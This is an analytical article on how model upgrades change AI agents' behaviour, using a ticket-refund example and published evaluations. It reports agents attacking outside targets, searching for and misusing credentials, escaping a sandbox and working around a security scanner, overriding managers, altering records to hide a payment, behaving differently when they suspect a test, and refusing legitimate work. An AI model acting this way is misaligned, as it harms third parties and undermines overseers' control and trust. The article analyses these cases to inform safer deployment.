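Each of the second model's refunds is within the limit, so it hasn't bypassed the permission check. Its behavior exposes a gap between the rule in the harness and the company's reason for having it. Nobody had reason to notice the gap before, because the old model tended to stop.

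In its sample prompt for Opus 4.6, Anthropic tells the model not to take destructive shortcuts around obstacles, such as skipping safety checks or discarding unfamiliar files that may be someone's unfinished work. A single request to Fable 5 can take many minutes and an autonomous run can last for hours, which Anthropic describes as one of the largest shifts for teams adopting the model. A longer run gives the agent more chances to meet an obstacle and more time to look for a way around it.

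Persistence can vary within one model. Late in a long session, Fable 5 occasionally states its next step and ends its turn without taking it. On the ticket desk, the agent could promise a customer a refund and then not issue it.

### Changed refusals

A new version may refuse requests that the old one accepted, either because training changed the model or because the provider added safety classifiers around it. Anthropic introduced live cyber-security safeguards with Opus 4.7, and requests on prohibited or high-risk topics may now be refused. OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while GPT-5.6 generates its output. These classifiers sometimes block legitimate work or pause the output for several seconds while they check it.

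Opus 5 and Fable 5 can also decline prompts that ask them to write out their reasoning, which could affect even a company that sells lamps. Suppose the ticket company's prompt tells the agent to write out its full reasoning before each refund so that reviewers can check it. After the upgrade, that safeguard could cause refusals. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation or a summary of the actions taken.

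A refusal partway through a task doesn't reverse the earlier steps. If the model declines to continue after issuing a refund, the customer has the money but no reply, and the next person to open the ticket may pay her again.

Developers can also set up a fallback so that an older model, Opus 4.8, handles requests that Fable 5 declines. The ticket agent could then run on Fable 5 for most tickets and on Opus 4.8 for the rest. Because the two models have different tendencies, a reviewer who assumed that the upgrade had replaced the old model everywhere would misread the log.

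A new model may also act differently because it refuses fewer requests. Anthropic says its newer models are much better at refusing only when they should, so developers no longer need some of the tricks they used to get around unnecessary refusals. But if the old model also refused some requests that the company running the agent would have wanted it to refuse, those refusals kept bad actions out of the log even though the harness had no control to block them. The company can't count on the new model to refuse the same requests.

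### Settings that nobody touched

Sometimes part of the difference comes from a changed default. When a request doesn't mention thinking, Opus 4.8 answers without a separate reasoning stage, but Opus 5 runs with thinking on. The thinking counts towards the request's limit on total output, so a limit that was ample for the old model could cut the new one off before it finishes its reply.

Turning thinking off again doesn't fully restore the old behaviour. With thinking disabled, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call into its visible text instead of sending it to the harness. The turn appears to finish normally, but the tool never runs. Anthropic notes that the stray text can also affect later turns.

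Google lowered the default thinking level from high in Gemini 3 Flash Preview to medium in Gemini 3.5 Flash. An upgrade may also change what a setting does, even when the developer has set it explicitly. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, Anthropic recalibrated how much text the model may generate at each effort level, so "medium" is not equivalent on the two models.

### How capability alone produces new actions

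A new model with exactly the same tendencies as the old one can still take unfamiliar actions if it is better at the steps that come before them.

Suppose the household-goods company gives its agent a longer job with fifty steps. The agent checks a month of deliveries against the courier's invoice and, in the last step, emails the courier to dispute the charges. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, and one failure ends the job, the agent completes n steps with probability s^n.

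| Steps completed | 95% success per step | 99% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 27.7% | 77.8% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 60.5% |

Raising the success rate of each step by four percentage points makes the agent about 1.5 times as likely to complete the first ten steps of a fifty-step task, but nearly eight times as likely to complete all fifty. The frequency of the last actions in a long task therefore rises the most. These actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, often have consequences outside the company.

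Suppose that 5% of the dispute emails contain a false accusation, whichever model writes them. In 100 attempts at the job, the old model would send about eight emails and have a 68% chance of making no false accusations. The new model would send about 60 emails and make about three false accusations. It would make more only because it sends more emails, and the pilot with the old model produced too few emails to reveal the problem.

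Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, because they can recover from a failed step and errors tend to cluster in difficult jobs. The figures therefore illustrate the effect but don't predict it. The guides report improvements of this kind. Opus 5 completes full coding tasks where earlier models left placeholders, according to Anthropic, and Fable 5 can keep working towards a goal for several days.

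### Cases that used to work

A new model can do better overall and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Suppose the ticket company tests both models on 1,000 past tickets. The old model gets 900 right and the new one gets 940. The new model corrects 70 of the old model's 100 mistakes, but it gets 30 tickets wrong that the old one got right. Half of its 60 errors are therefore new, which the rise in accuracy from 90% to 94% doesn't show.

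Before companies used language models as agents, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They looked at people who make decisions with advice from an AI system and learn from experience when to trust it, and found that a more accurate update could make the person and the system perform worse together. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the ticket example, that is 870 ÷ 900, or 96.7%.

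This could happen at the ticket desk. Staff know which kinds of ticket the old model gets wrong and catch 90% of its errors on them, so 10 of its 100 errors reach customers. After the upgrade, 30 errors remain on those familiar kinds of ticket, and staff miss 3. Another 30 errors are new, and they occur on kinds of ticket where staff have learned to trust the model. If staff catch only 40% of these, they miss 18. In total, 21 errors now reach customers instead of 10, even though the model makes 60 errors instead of 100.

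Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied the same effect in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). They used the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They reduced negative flips by training the new model to agree with the old one, giving extra weight to the examples the old one had classified correctly.

Apple researchers extended the work to language models in *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024). When they updated the underlying model and repeated the same task-specific training on it, some answers that had been correct became wrong. An additional component trained for compatibility reduced these negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. These models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. The remedies also require access to the model's training,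 which a company that rents a model from a provider usually doesn't have.

Agents make negative flips harder to count because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model handles each ticket correctly 95% of the time, the chance that it succeeds on a first run and fails on a second is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. Two runs of the same model over 1,000 tickets would show about 48 negative flips, even though nothing had changed. A company that runs each ticket only once per model can't distinguish these chance failures from tickets that the new model really handles worse.

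### Do upgrades make an agent safer?

One argument that newer models behave better starts from the fact that many of an agent's mistakes are misunderstandings. Anthropic says that less capable models are more likely to misread a situation and make obvious errors, and that its newer models do better on most tests of whether they behave as intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports the model's pre-release tests, found "no new concerning alignment properties". OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model yet and says it excels at respecting the boundaries of a task.

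However, Anthropic argues in the same account that a more capable model is better at finding routes that nobody thought to block, and concludes that risk doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do grows as agents gain capability and access. OpenAI monitors Astra for misalignment and triggers alerts when necessary, so it doesn't rely only on the model's good average behaviour.

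Both arguments can be true of the same upgrade, because one is mainly about common small errors and the other about rare large ones. Suppose the ticket agent pays refunds without approval. The old model wrongly refunds $14 on 2% of tickets, and the new one does so on 0.5%. But the new model can also find other customers who bought the same product, which the old model never managed to do. Once in 20,000 tickets, it reads a complaint about a faulty lamp, finds the other 500 customers who bought one, and refunds each of them $20.

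| Average loss per 1,000 tickets | Old model | New model | New model with a $500 daily refund cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong refunds | $280 | $70 | $70 |
| Refunds to everyone who bought the lamp | $0 | $500 | $25 |
| Total | $280 | $570 | $95 |

The new model makes a quarter as many ordinary mistakes, but the upgrade still doubles the average loss unless the cap is in place, in which case it cuts the loss by about two-thirds. The company would probably see only the improvement at first, because at a thousand tickets a day the first mass refund would take an average of 20 days to occur.

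Whether an upgrade makes this agent safer therefore depends heavily on limits that the company may not have needed before. Anthropic similarly distinguishes defences in the model, such as training and system prompts, which shape what an agent tends to do, from restrictions on its environment, which set what it can reach. A classifier that checks the agent's actions is not a firm limit either. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run, so about one in six gets through. If a new model attempted such actions six times as often and the classifier caught the same share, about as many would get through as with the old model and no classifier.

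## Experiments that run different models in the same agent

Researchers can measure how a model upgrade changes an agent by running the old and new models in the same harness on the same tasks and comparing what they do. The harness has to stay fixed because changing it can alter the results as much as changing the model. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Devstral Small 2, with different prompts in mini-SWE-agent, an open-source harness for coding agents. On a standard set of 500 software issues, the agent resolved 37.8% with one version of the prompt and 62.4% after a revision that changed how the model issues commands. A different revision lowered the rate from 56.4% to 50.6%.

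### Changed habits and changed abilities

A new model may act differently because it can do something the old one couldn't, or because it has different habits. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (Jacopin, 2026) reports examples of both. Jacopin asked each model to write a priority queue, a program component that returns items in order of priority. The request included tests, which are short checks that the code works, and Jacopin recorded whether each model's output kept them.

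In the programming language Rust, where the tests sit in a separate block, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote working code but left out every test. Opus 4.6 kept all 28 tests in each of ten runs, and its code passed them. All four models could do the programming, so the difference was in how they treated the tests. Haiku 3, a smaller Claude model, wrote invalid Rust, while Haiku 4.5 wrote code that passed every test, so those two models differed in ability.

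A behavior can also disappear in one model version and return in a later one. When the tests were in Python, Haiku 3 kept them all, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. A team that moved from Haiku 3 to 3.5 would have lost its tests without any error message.

The Opus result is weaker than it looks because Jacopin ran Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 only once each, in a smaller experiment with 22 tests, but ran Opus 4.6 in the main experiment with 28. Jacopin also ran Mistral Medium, from another company, in both experiments. It kept every test in all 50 of its runs in the main experiment but none in its single run in the smaller one. The older Opus models may therefore have dropped the tests partly by chance or because of the different set-up. Even ten runs in which a model keeps every test are compatible with it dropping the tests up to 26% of the time. The models also wrote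 the code in a single response, without the tools an agent would have.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured a clearer change in ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI told agents to take control of a well-protected simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

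AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and asked for the attack, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably failed because it lacked the ability. The network was easier to attack than many real ones in some respects, because nobody was defending it and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The test measured only what the models could do when told to, so it doesn't show how often they would attack a network unasked.

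The distinction affects how a company should respond to an upgrade. If a new model has stopped keeping tests, a line in the system prompt may fix it. If the model can now get into systems that its predecessor couldn't, the company needs to restrict what the agent can reach.

A change in a model's habits can easily look like a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, according to the account of the study in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). In the first version of the 2023 study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers also fell, from 97.6% to 2.4%.

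In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become much less capable. They pointed out that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as it stood, even when it was correct. On the prime-number test, which contained only primes, neither version was reliably working out the answer. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't.

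These models are long out of date. Despite the criticism, the change could still cause problems. Any company whose software ran GPT-4's code without editing it would have seen failures in June. It could have fixed them by removing the formatting marks, without looking for a more capable model.

### Better scores and new failures

A coding agent with a new model can also score higher on average but fail at tasks it used to complete. Muse and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger Opus 4.5 in the same version of mini-SWE-agent. Opus resolved 76.8% of the 500 issues and Sonnet 71.4%, a gain of 27 issues. They had sorted the issues into 52 groups of similar cases, and Opus did worse than Sonnet in 7 of those groups.

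They also compared Devstral Small 2 with Kimi K2, from a different company. The success rate rose from 56.4% to 63.4%, but 13 of the 52 groups got worse.

Some of these declines are probably due to chance. The comparisons used one set of results for each model, and the groups contained about ten issues on average, so one more failure was enough for a group to count as worse. The comparisons also differ from an ordinary upgrade, because one moves to a larger model and the other to a different developer's model.

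*AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for two successive model versions, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on the same 500 issues. The paper presents a new harness and compares it with two existing ones, for which it averages the two models' scores.

| Harness | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent | 78.0% | 71.2% | 74.6% |

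In mini-SWE-agent, the newer model resolved six fewer issues, a difference that could easily be chance. In Live-SWE-agent it resolved 34 fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance. But one of the two baselines mixes previously reported scores with scores that the researchers reproduced, so the models may not have run under identical conditions. The comparison suggests, but doesn't establish, that an upgrade can suit one harness better than another.

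A new model can also cause trouble by formatting its answers differently. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each, and checked the results by hand. The models were fairly consistent with each other in writing code for logging in users and querying databases, but differed more when asked for JSON, a structured text format that other programs read. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped the requested data in extra information, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python. If the ticket agent's harness looks for an order number in a particular place, a change like this could make the harness reject a correct answer.

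This is the weakest comparison because the researchers used Claude's website, which didn't let them fix the exact model version or its settings. They report examples instead of failure rates. In one case, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but the version of the function it wrote the next day failed one. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to Anthropic's infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

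### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI studied how often an agent takes a harmful action on its own initiative, which experiments on coding success don't measure. It simulated a difficult cyber-security exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other models simulated the results of every tool call, so the agent couldn't reach anything real. AISI then looked for runs in which the agent attacked parties outside the exercise.

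A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs or the settings for each model, so the three set-ups may have differed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives a lower figure from AISI's tests of Astra, 60 out of 499 runs, or 12%. Neither source explains the difference. However, AISI states that Astra carried out these attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

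The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Astra's 12% attack rate comes from runs in which the instructions didn't mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. This thirtyfold reduction is much larger than the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a company still couldn't ignore a 0.4% rate if each attack might do serious damage.

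The number of completed attacks depends on both a model's willingness to attack and its ability to finish. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs. If one completes 73% of its attempts and the other 16%, they will complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, although they are equally willing. Astra's greater skill could therefore account for part of the increase. Completed attacks still matter most to a company deciding what to allow, whichever factor caused them.

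The older models' low rates don't mean that they reliably obeyed the rules. In an earlier AISI comparison of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all five tried to cheat on cyber-security tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, counting shortcuts and other prohibited actions, most of them presumably less serious than an attack on outsiders.

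Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, never did. The harness automatically replied that Astra should use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

A similar reply could cause trouble for the ticket agent. Suppose the harness answers any question asked outside office hours with "Please use your judgement." The old model never asks questions then, so the reply has no effect for months. A more cautious new model asks whether to refund a doubtful claim, receives the reply and issues the refund.

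### Fewer unwanted actions in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's own tests of the same upgrade, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, mostly found a large improvement.

| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way past a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
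| Causes an unintended outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI created the reviewer and warning tests after it had finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model on them, which makes the improvement more convincing. But it developed the planted-target test after a July 2026 incident involving earlier models. Tests based on one model's known failures are likely to make its successor look better than it is, because the successor may fail in other ways. OpenAI also chose difficult or ambiguous cases, so none of the rates estimates how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

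The last two rows show how a harness can change the apparent size of an upgrade. Rules on when to ask the user for confirmation more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes but hardly changed Astra's. Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the rules and 2.7 times with them. A company that already requires confirmation would gain less from the upgrade than the comparison without rules suggests.

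OpenAI also tried to estimate what Astra would do in everyday work by replaying 54,218 past tasks in which its staff had used Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both models produce that turn again. Another model simulated the results of their tool calls, and an automated monitor graded any misbehaviour.

Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times, or in 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 times, or 0.135%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines this level of misbehaviour as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. If the flags are independent and the models are equally prone to such behaviour, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

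Even in this test, the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials, the keys and passwords that give access to other systems. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key in its settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. If the household-goods company logged only the number of serious incidents, it would see an improvement and might miss the increase in credential searches.

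The replay doesn't isolate the model completely, because each model used its own system prompt. It also can't show whether Astra would have got into different situations earlier in the task, since both models started their turn from the same conversation. Of the three factors behind an action, the replay mainly measures what the agent attempts once it is in a situation.

The monitor OpenAI used to identify misbehaviour relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI found separately that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from missed cases. OpenAI treats the replay as an additional signal about risk inside the company and warns that outside use may differ.

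### Successive Claude models in two simulated offices

Anthropic's models don't show a steady trend either. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from several companies in simulated workplaces, running each model 20 times per scenario. An auditing model played the people and systems around the agent, and GPT-5.5 graded the transcripts.

In one scenario, the agent works at an AI laboratory and has already objected to an experiment, but its managers decide to go ahead. The researchers counted runs in which the agent blocked or altered the experiment without permission but told the team. In the other scenario, a company founder asks the agent to tidy up records in a way that hides a suspicious payment to himself, and the researchers counted runs in which the agent altered the records.

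The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

| Model | Overrode the managers | Range | Altered the records | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 22–61% | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 43–82% | 8 of 20 | 22–61% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3–30% | 3 of 20 | 5–36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 11–47% | 1 of 20 | 1–24% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest count in both scenarios, and Opus 4.7 had much lower counts. A company that moved from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 might have seen unwanted actions rise and then fall. Most of the ranges overlap, though, so several of the differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference is that Opus 4.7 overrode managers less often than Opus 4.6.

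The two scenarios also measure different faults. Overriding managers shows too much initiative, and altering the founder's records shows too much willingness to obey. An upgrade can reduce one fault and increase the other. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, unauthorised interventions rose from 5 runs to 7, while record-tampering fell from 17 to 13. These differences are too small to establish a trend, but a single safety score would hide them.

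Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models. They searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and refined these two scenarios partly by testing them on Opus 4.5. A model with a low failure count may fail more often in a slightly different scenario.

### How simulated tests can mislead

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort level.

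This can make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of runs when they believe the situation is real, and never when they suspect a test. If the old model suspects a test in 28% of runs and the new one in 41%, their measured rates will be 7.2% and 5.9%, even though both would misbehave equally often in real use.

In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to examine the model.

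In its replay of Codex tasks, OpenAI tried to control for models suspecting a test by excluding cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned one. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The check helps, but it can't remove cases in which a model suspects a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse, if it concludes that nobody will be harmed. AISI could not tell how much this affected Astra's attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do on real systems.

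Models have also taken such actions outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) documents 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in July 2026, during cyber-security tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The incidents show that real targets don't always deter a model, but the counts don't show that Mythos 5 is eight or nine times as likely to act this way, because the actions came from a few connected behaviours.

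Even identical settings can distort a comparison. Lynch and colleagues also asked models to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In the transcripts, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". But the models were told in the prompt that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. In 90 attempts each, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label 62.2% of the time and Opus 4.7 83.3%.

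Opus 4.8 initially had a lower rate of wrong labels than the other two models, at 50.0%, because it often reached its output limit while still reasoning and gave no label. When the researchers raised the limit, the rate rose to 74.4%. A company that gives two models the same output limit could likewise mistake a model's failure to finish an action for good judgement.

The experiment also matters for companies that use a model to review their agent's logs. If a company upgrades the reviewing model and the agent together, either upgrade could explain a fall in reported errors. Using the same reviewer for logs from before and after the agent's upgrade avoids this problem, although the reviewer may still be biased. Clear grading instructions also help. A stricter definition of "compliant" cut the Claude models' rates of wrong labels to between 6.7% and 23.3%.

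### Opposite results for one upgrade

All these comparisons show that changing the model can change how an agent behaves, but their results differ on whether an upgrade makes unwanted actions more or less common. They differ most on the upgrade from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. AISI found more attacks on outside targets with Astra, while OpenAI found fewer unwanted actions in nearly all its tests.

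Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI's planted-target test and AISI's simulation each gave the agent a very hard security problem and an opportunity to attack something outside its task. In OpenAI's test, the target was a service inside the test system that held another copy of the answer, and Astra never attacked it. In AISI's simulation, the targets were outsiders on a simulated internet, and Astra sometimes attacked them. A model that has learned to leave one kind of target alone may still attack another. OpenAI acknowledges that its result, from two planted services, is limited evidence about other tasks.

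An upgrade can therefore reduce unwanted actions in office work and increase them in security work. OpenAI's office tests include unauthorised payments and messages, so they are more relevant to the ticket company than AISI's simulated attacks. In those office tests, without the confirmation rules, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 38.0%. This difference is a good reason to try the new model, but not to let it issue refunds without a limit.

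The tests on both sides also catch only failures that somebody thought of beforehand. AISI based its simulation on earlier incidents, and says that finding failures no previous model has shown is an urgent, unsolved problem. If a new model's most expensive mistake is to refund everyone who bought a particular lamp, none of these experiments would reveal it.

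## Changes of behaviour in deployed agents and how their causes were found

Researchers who compare two models can hold everything else fixed. In a deployed agent, the prompt, tools, settings and users may all change within weeks of a model upgrade. When the agent starts to behave differently, someone has to work out which change caused it.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

The closest public example of a new model taking actions that its predecessors had not comes from internal use at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, the same one that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI allowed its staff limited use of the model and monitored that use.

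In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions ask participants to open a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It was running in a sandbox meant to block outside access, and it spent an hour finding a weakness that let it publish the results.

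OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it. Several later record-breaking submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same benchmark. Leaking a training method did little obvious harm, but if the model had published customer records, people would also have seen them before the request was closed.

In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then worked around the scanner and disclosed this both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

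OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, after finding that its models got worse at this in long sessions. It added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions in a session for signs that the model is getting around a limit, and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. On the ticket desk, a similar monitor could catch two $14 refunds to a customer who was owed $28, even though each refund would pass a check on its own.

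To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low in severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out. Another company might have rated that as more severe. OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

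OpenAI's account, in which earlier models gave up at the same obstacle, is good evidence that the new model was more persistent, but the set-up may also have contributed. OpenAI doesn't state that the earlier models ran with the same harness, instructions and time limits. A model designed for long tasks may have had more time than its predecessors to look for a weakness.

OpenAI writes that earlier models gave up on that part of the task, so they seem to have attempted the pull request too. If so, the sandbox had looked secure partly because the models stopped trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a weakness that lets the agent out. An agent that stops after three attempts gets out about 3% of the time (1 − 0.99^3), while one that makes 200 attempts gets out about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99^200). A control that has blocked every attempt by an old model may therefore fail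 against a new one, even if the control hasn't changed.

The cause of the recovery is less clear than the cause of the failure. Before restoring access, OpenAI retrained the model, added the monitor and gave users a better view of long sessions. Making these changes together was sensible for reducing risk, but it means the quiet weeks that followed don't show which of them helped.

### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

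In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that Claude had become worse. The problems they reported varied widely depending on when they used it and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

The developer benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, used Claude to analyse logs of 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 session files. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

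These measures are useful because they describe what the agent did, so they depend less on the user's mood than complaints do. An agent that edits a file without reading it can put new code in the middle of an old comment or repeat a function that already exists. On the ticket desk, the equivalent would be the number of account lookups per refund.

According to the analysis, the cause was a reduction in the model's thinking, which Anthropic had begun to hide from users in early March. The share of thinking sections that were hidden in benvanik's logs rose above half on 8 March, the same day that complaints about quality appeared.

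Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He said the stored transcripts don't contain the hidden text, so a model reading them might wrongly conclude that the thinking had stopped. But he confirmed two other changes that could have reduced thinking. Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February with a mode in which the model decides how long to think, and the default effort dropped to medium in early March.

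Anthropic published its full explanation on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
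| A prompt instruction to write less | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic had lowered the default effort because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. The bug came from an attempt to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but it kept clearing it every turn, so the agent continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions.

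So benvanik was partly right. The change to the default did reduce the effort the model put into thinking. Users could see that the reasoning had been hidden, and because this happened within days of the change to the default, it looked like the cause.

Anthropic's own checks had missed the faults. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It had also tested the instruction to write less for several weeks without seeing a problem. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

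Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, together with the prompt instruction that caused this last fault. A developer who upgraded that day and saw worse code would naturally have suspected the new model, but the instruction lowered the older model's score by the same amount.

### How much of the fall did the three faults explain?

Setting benvanik's weekly figures beside the dates of the changes gives a less tidy picture.

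| Week starting | Files read per edit | Changes during the week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Data begins on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 launches with the new thinking mode |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort drops to medium |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | The reasoning bug appears |
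| 30 March | 1.6 | Data ends on 1 April |

Most of the fall in reads per edit happened before 4 March, when the earliest of Anthropic's three faults began, so the faults can explain only the later part, from about 3 to about 2. The drop from 5.2 to 2.8 in mid-February followed the launch of Opus 4.6, so the new model may have caused some of the change. But the launch changed the model and its thinking mode together, and benvanik grouped the reads and edits by date rather than by model.

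The early figures are also based on far fewer edits. The 72 edits without a prior read in the first period were 6.2% of the total, so there were about 1,160 edits in all. The same calculation gives about 14,900 edits for 8–23 March. Between the two periods, benvanik went from running one to three sessions at a time to running ten or more, spread over ten projects.

A change in the mix of work can lower the ratio even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Suppose the agent reads seven files per edit in a large old project and two in a small new one. If 80% of edits are in the old project, the overall ratio is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6. If only 20% are, it is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3. Calculating the ratio separately for each project would show no change in either. The expansion to ten projects can't explain the mid-February drop in benvanik's logs, which came before it, but it makes the March figures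 harder to interpret.

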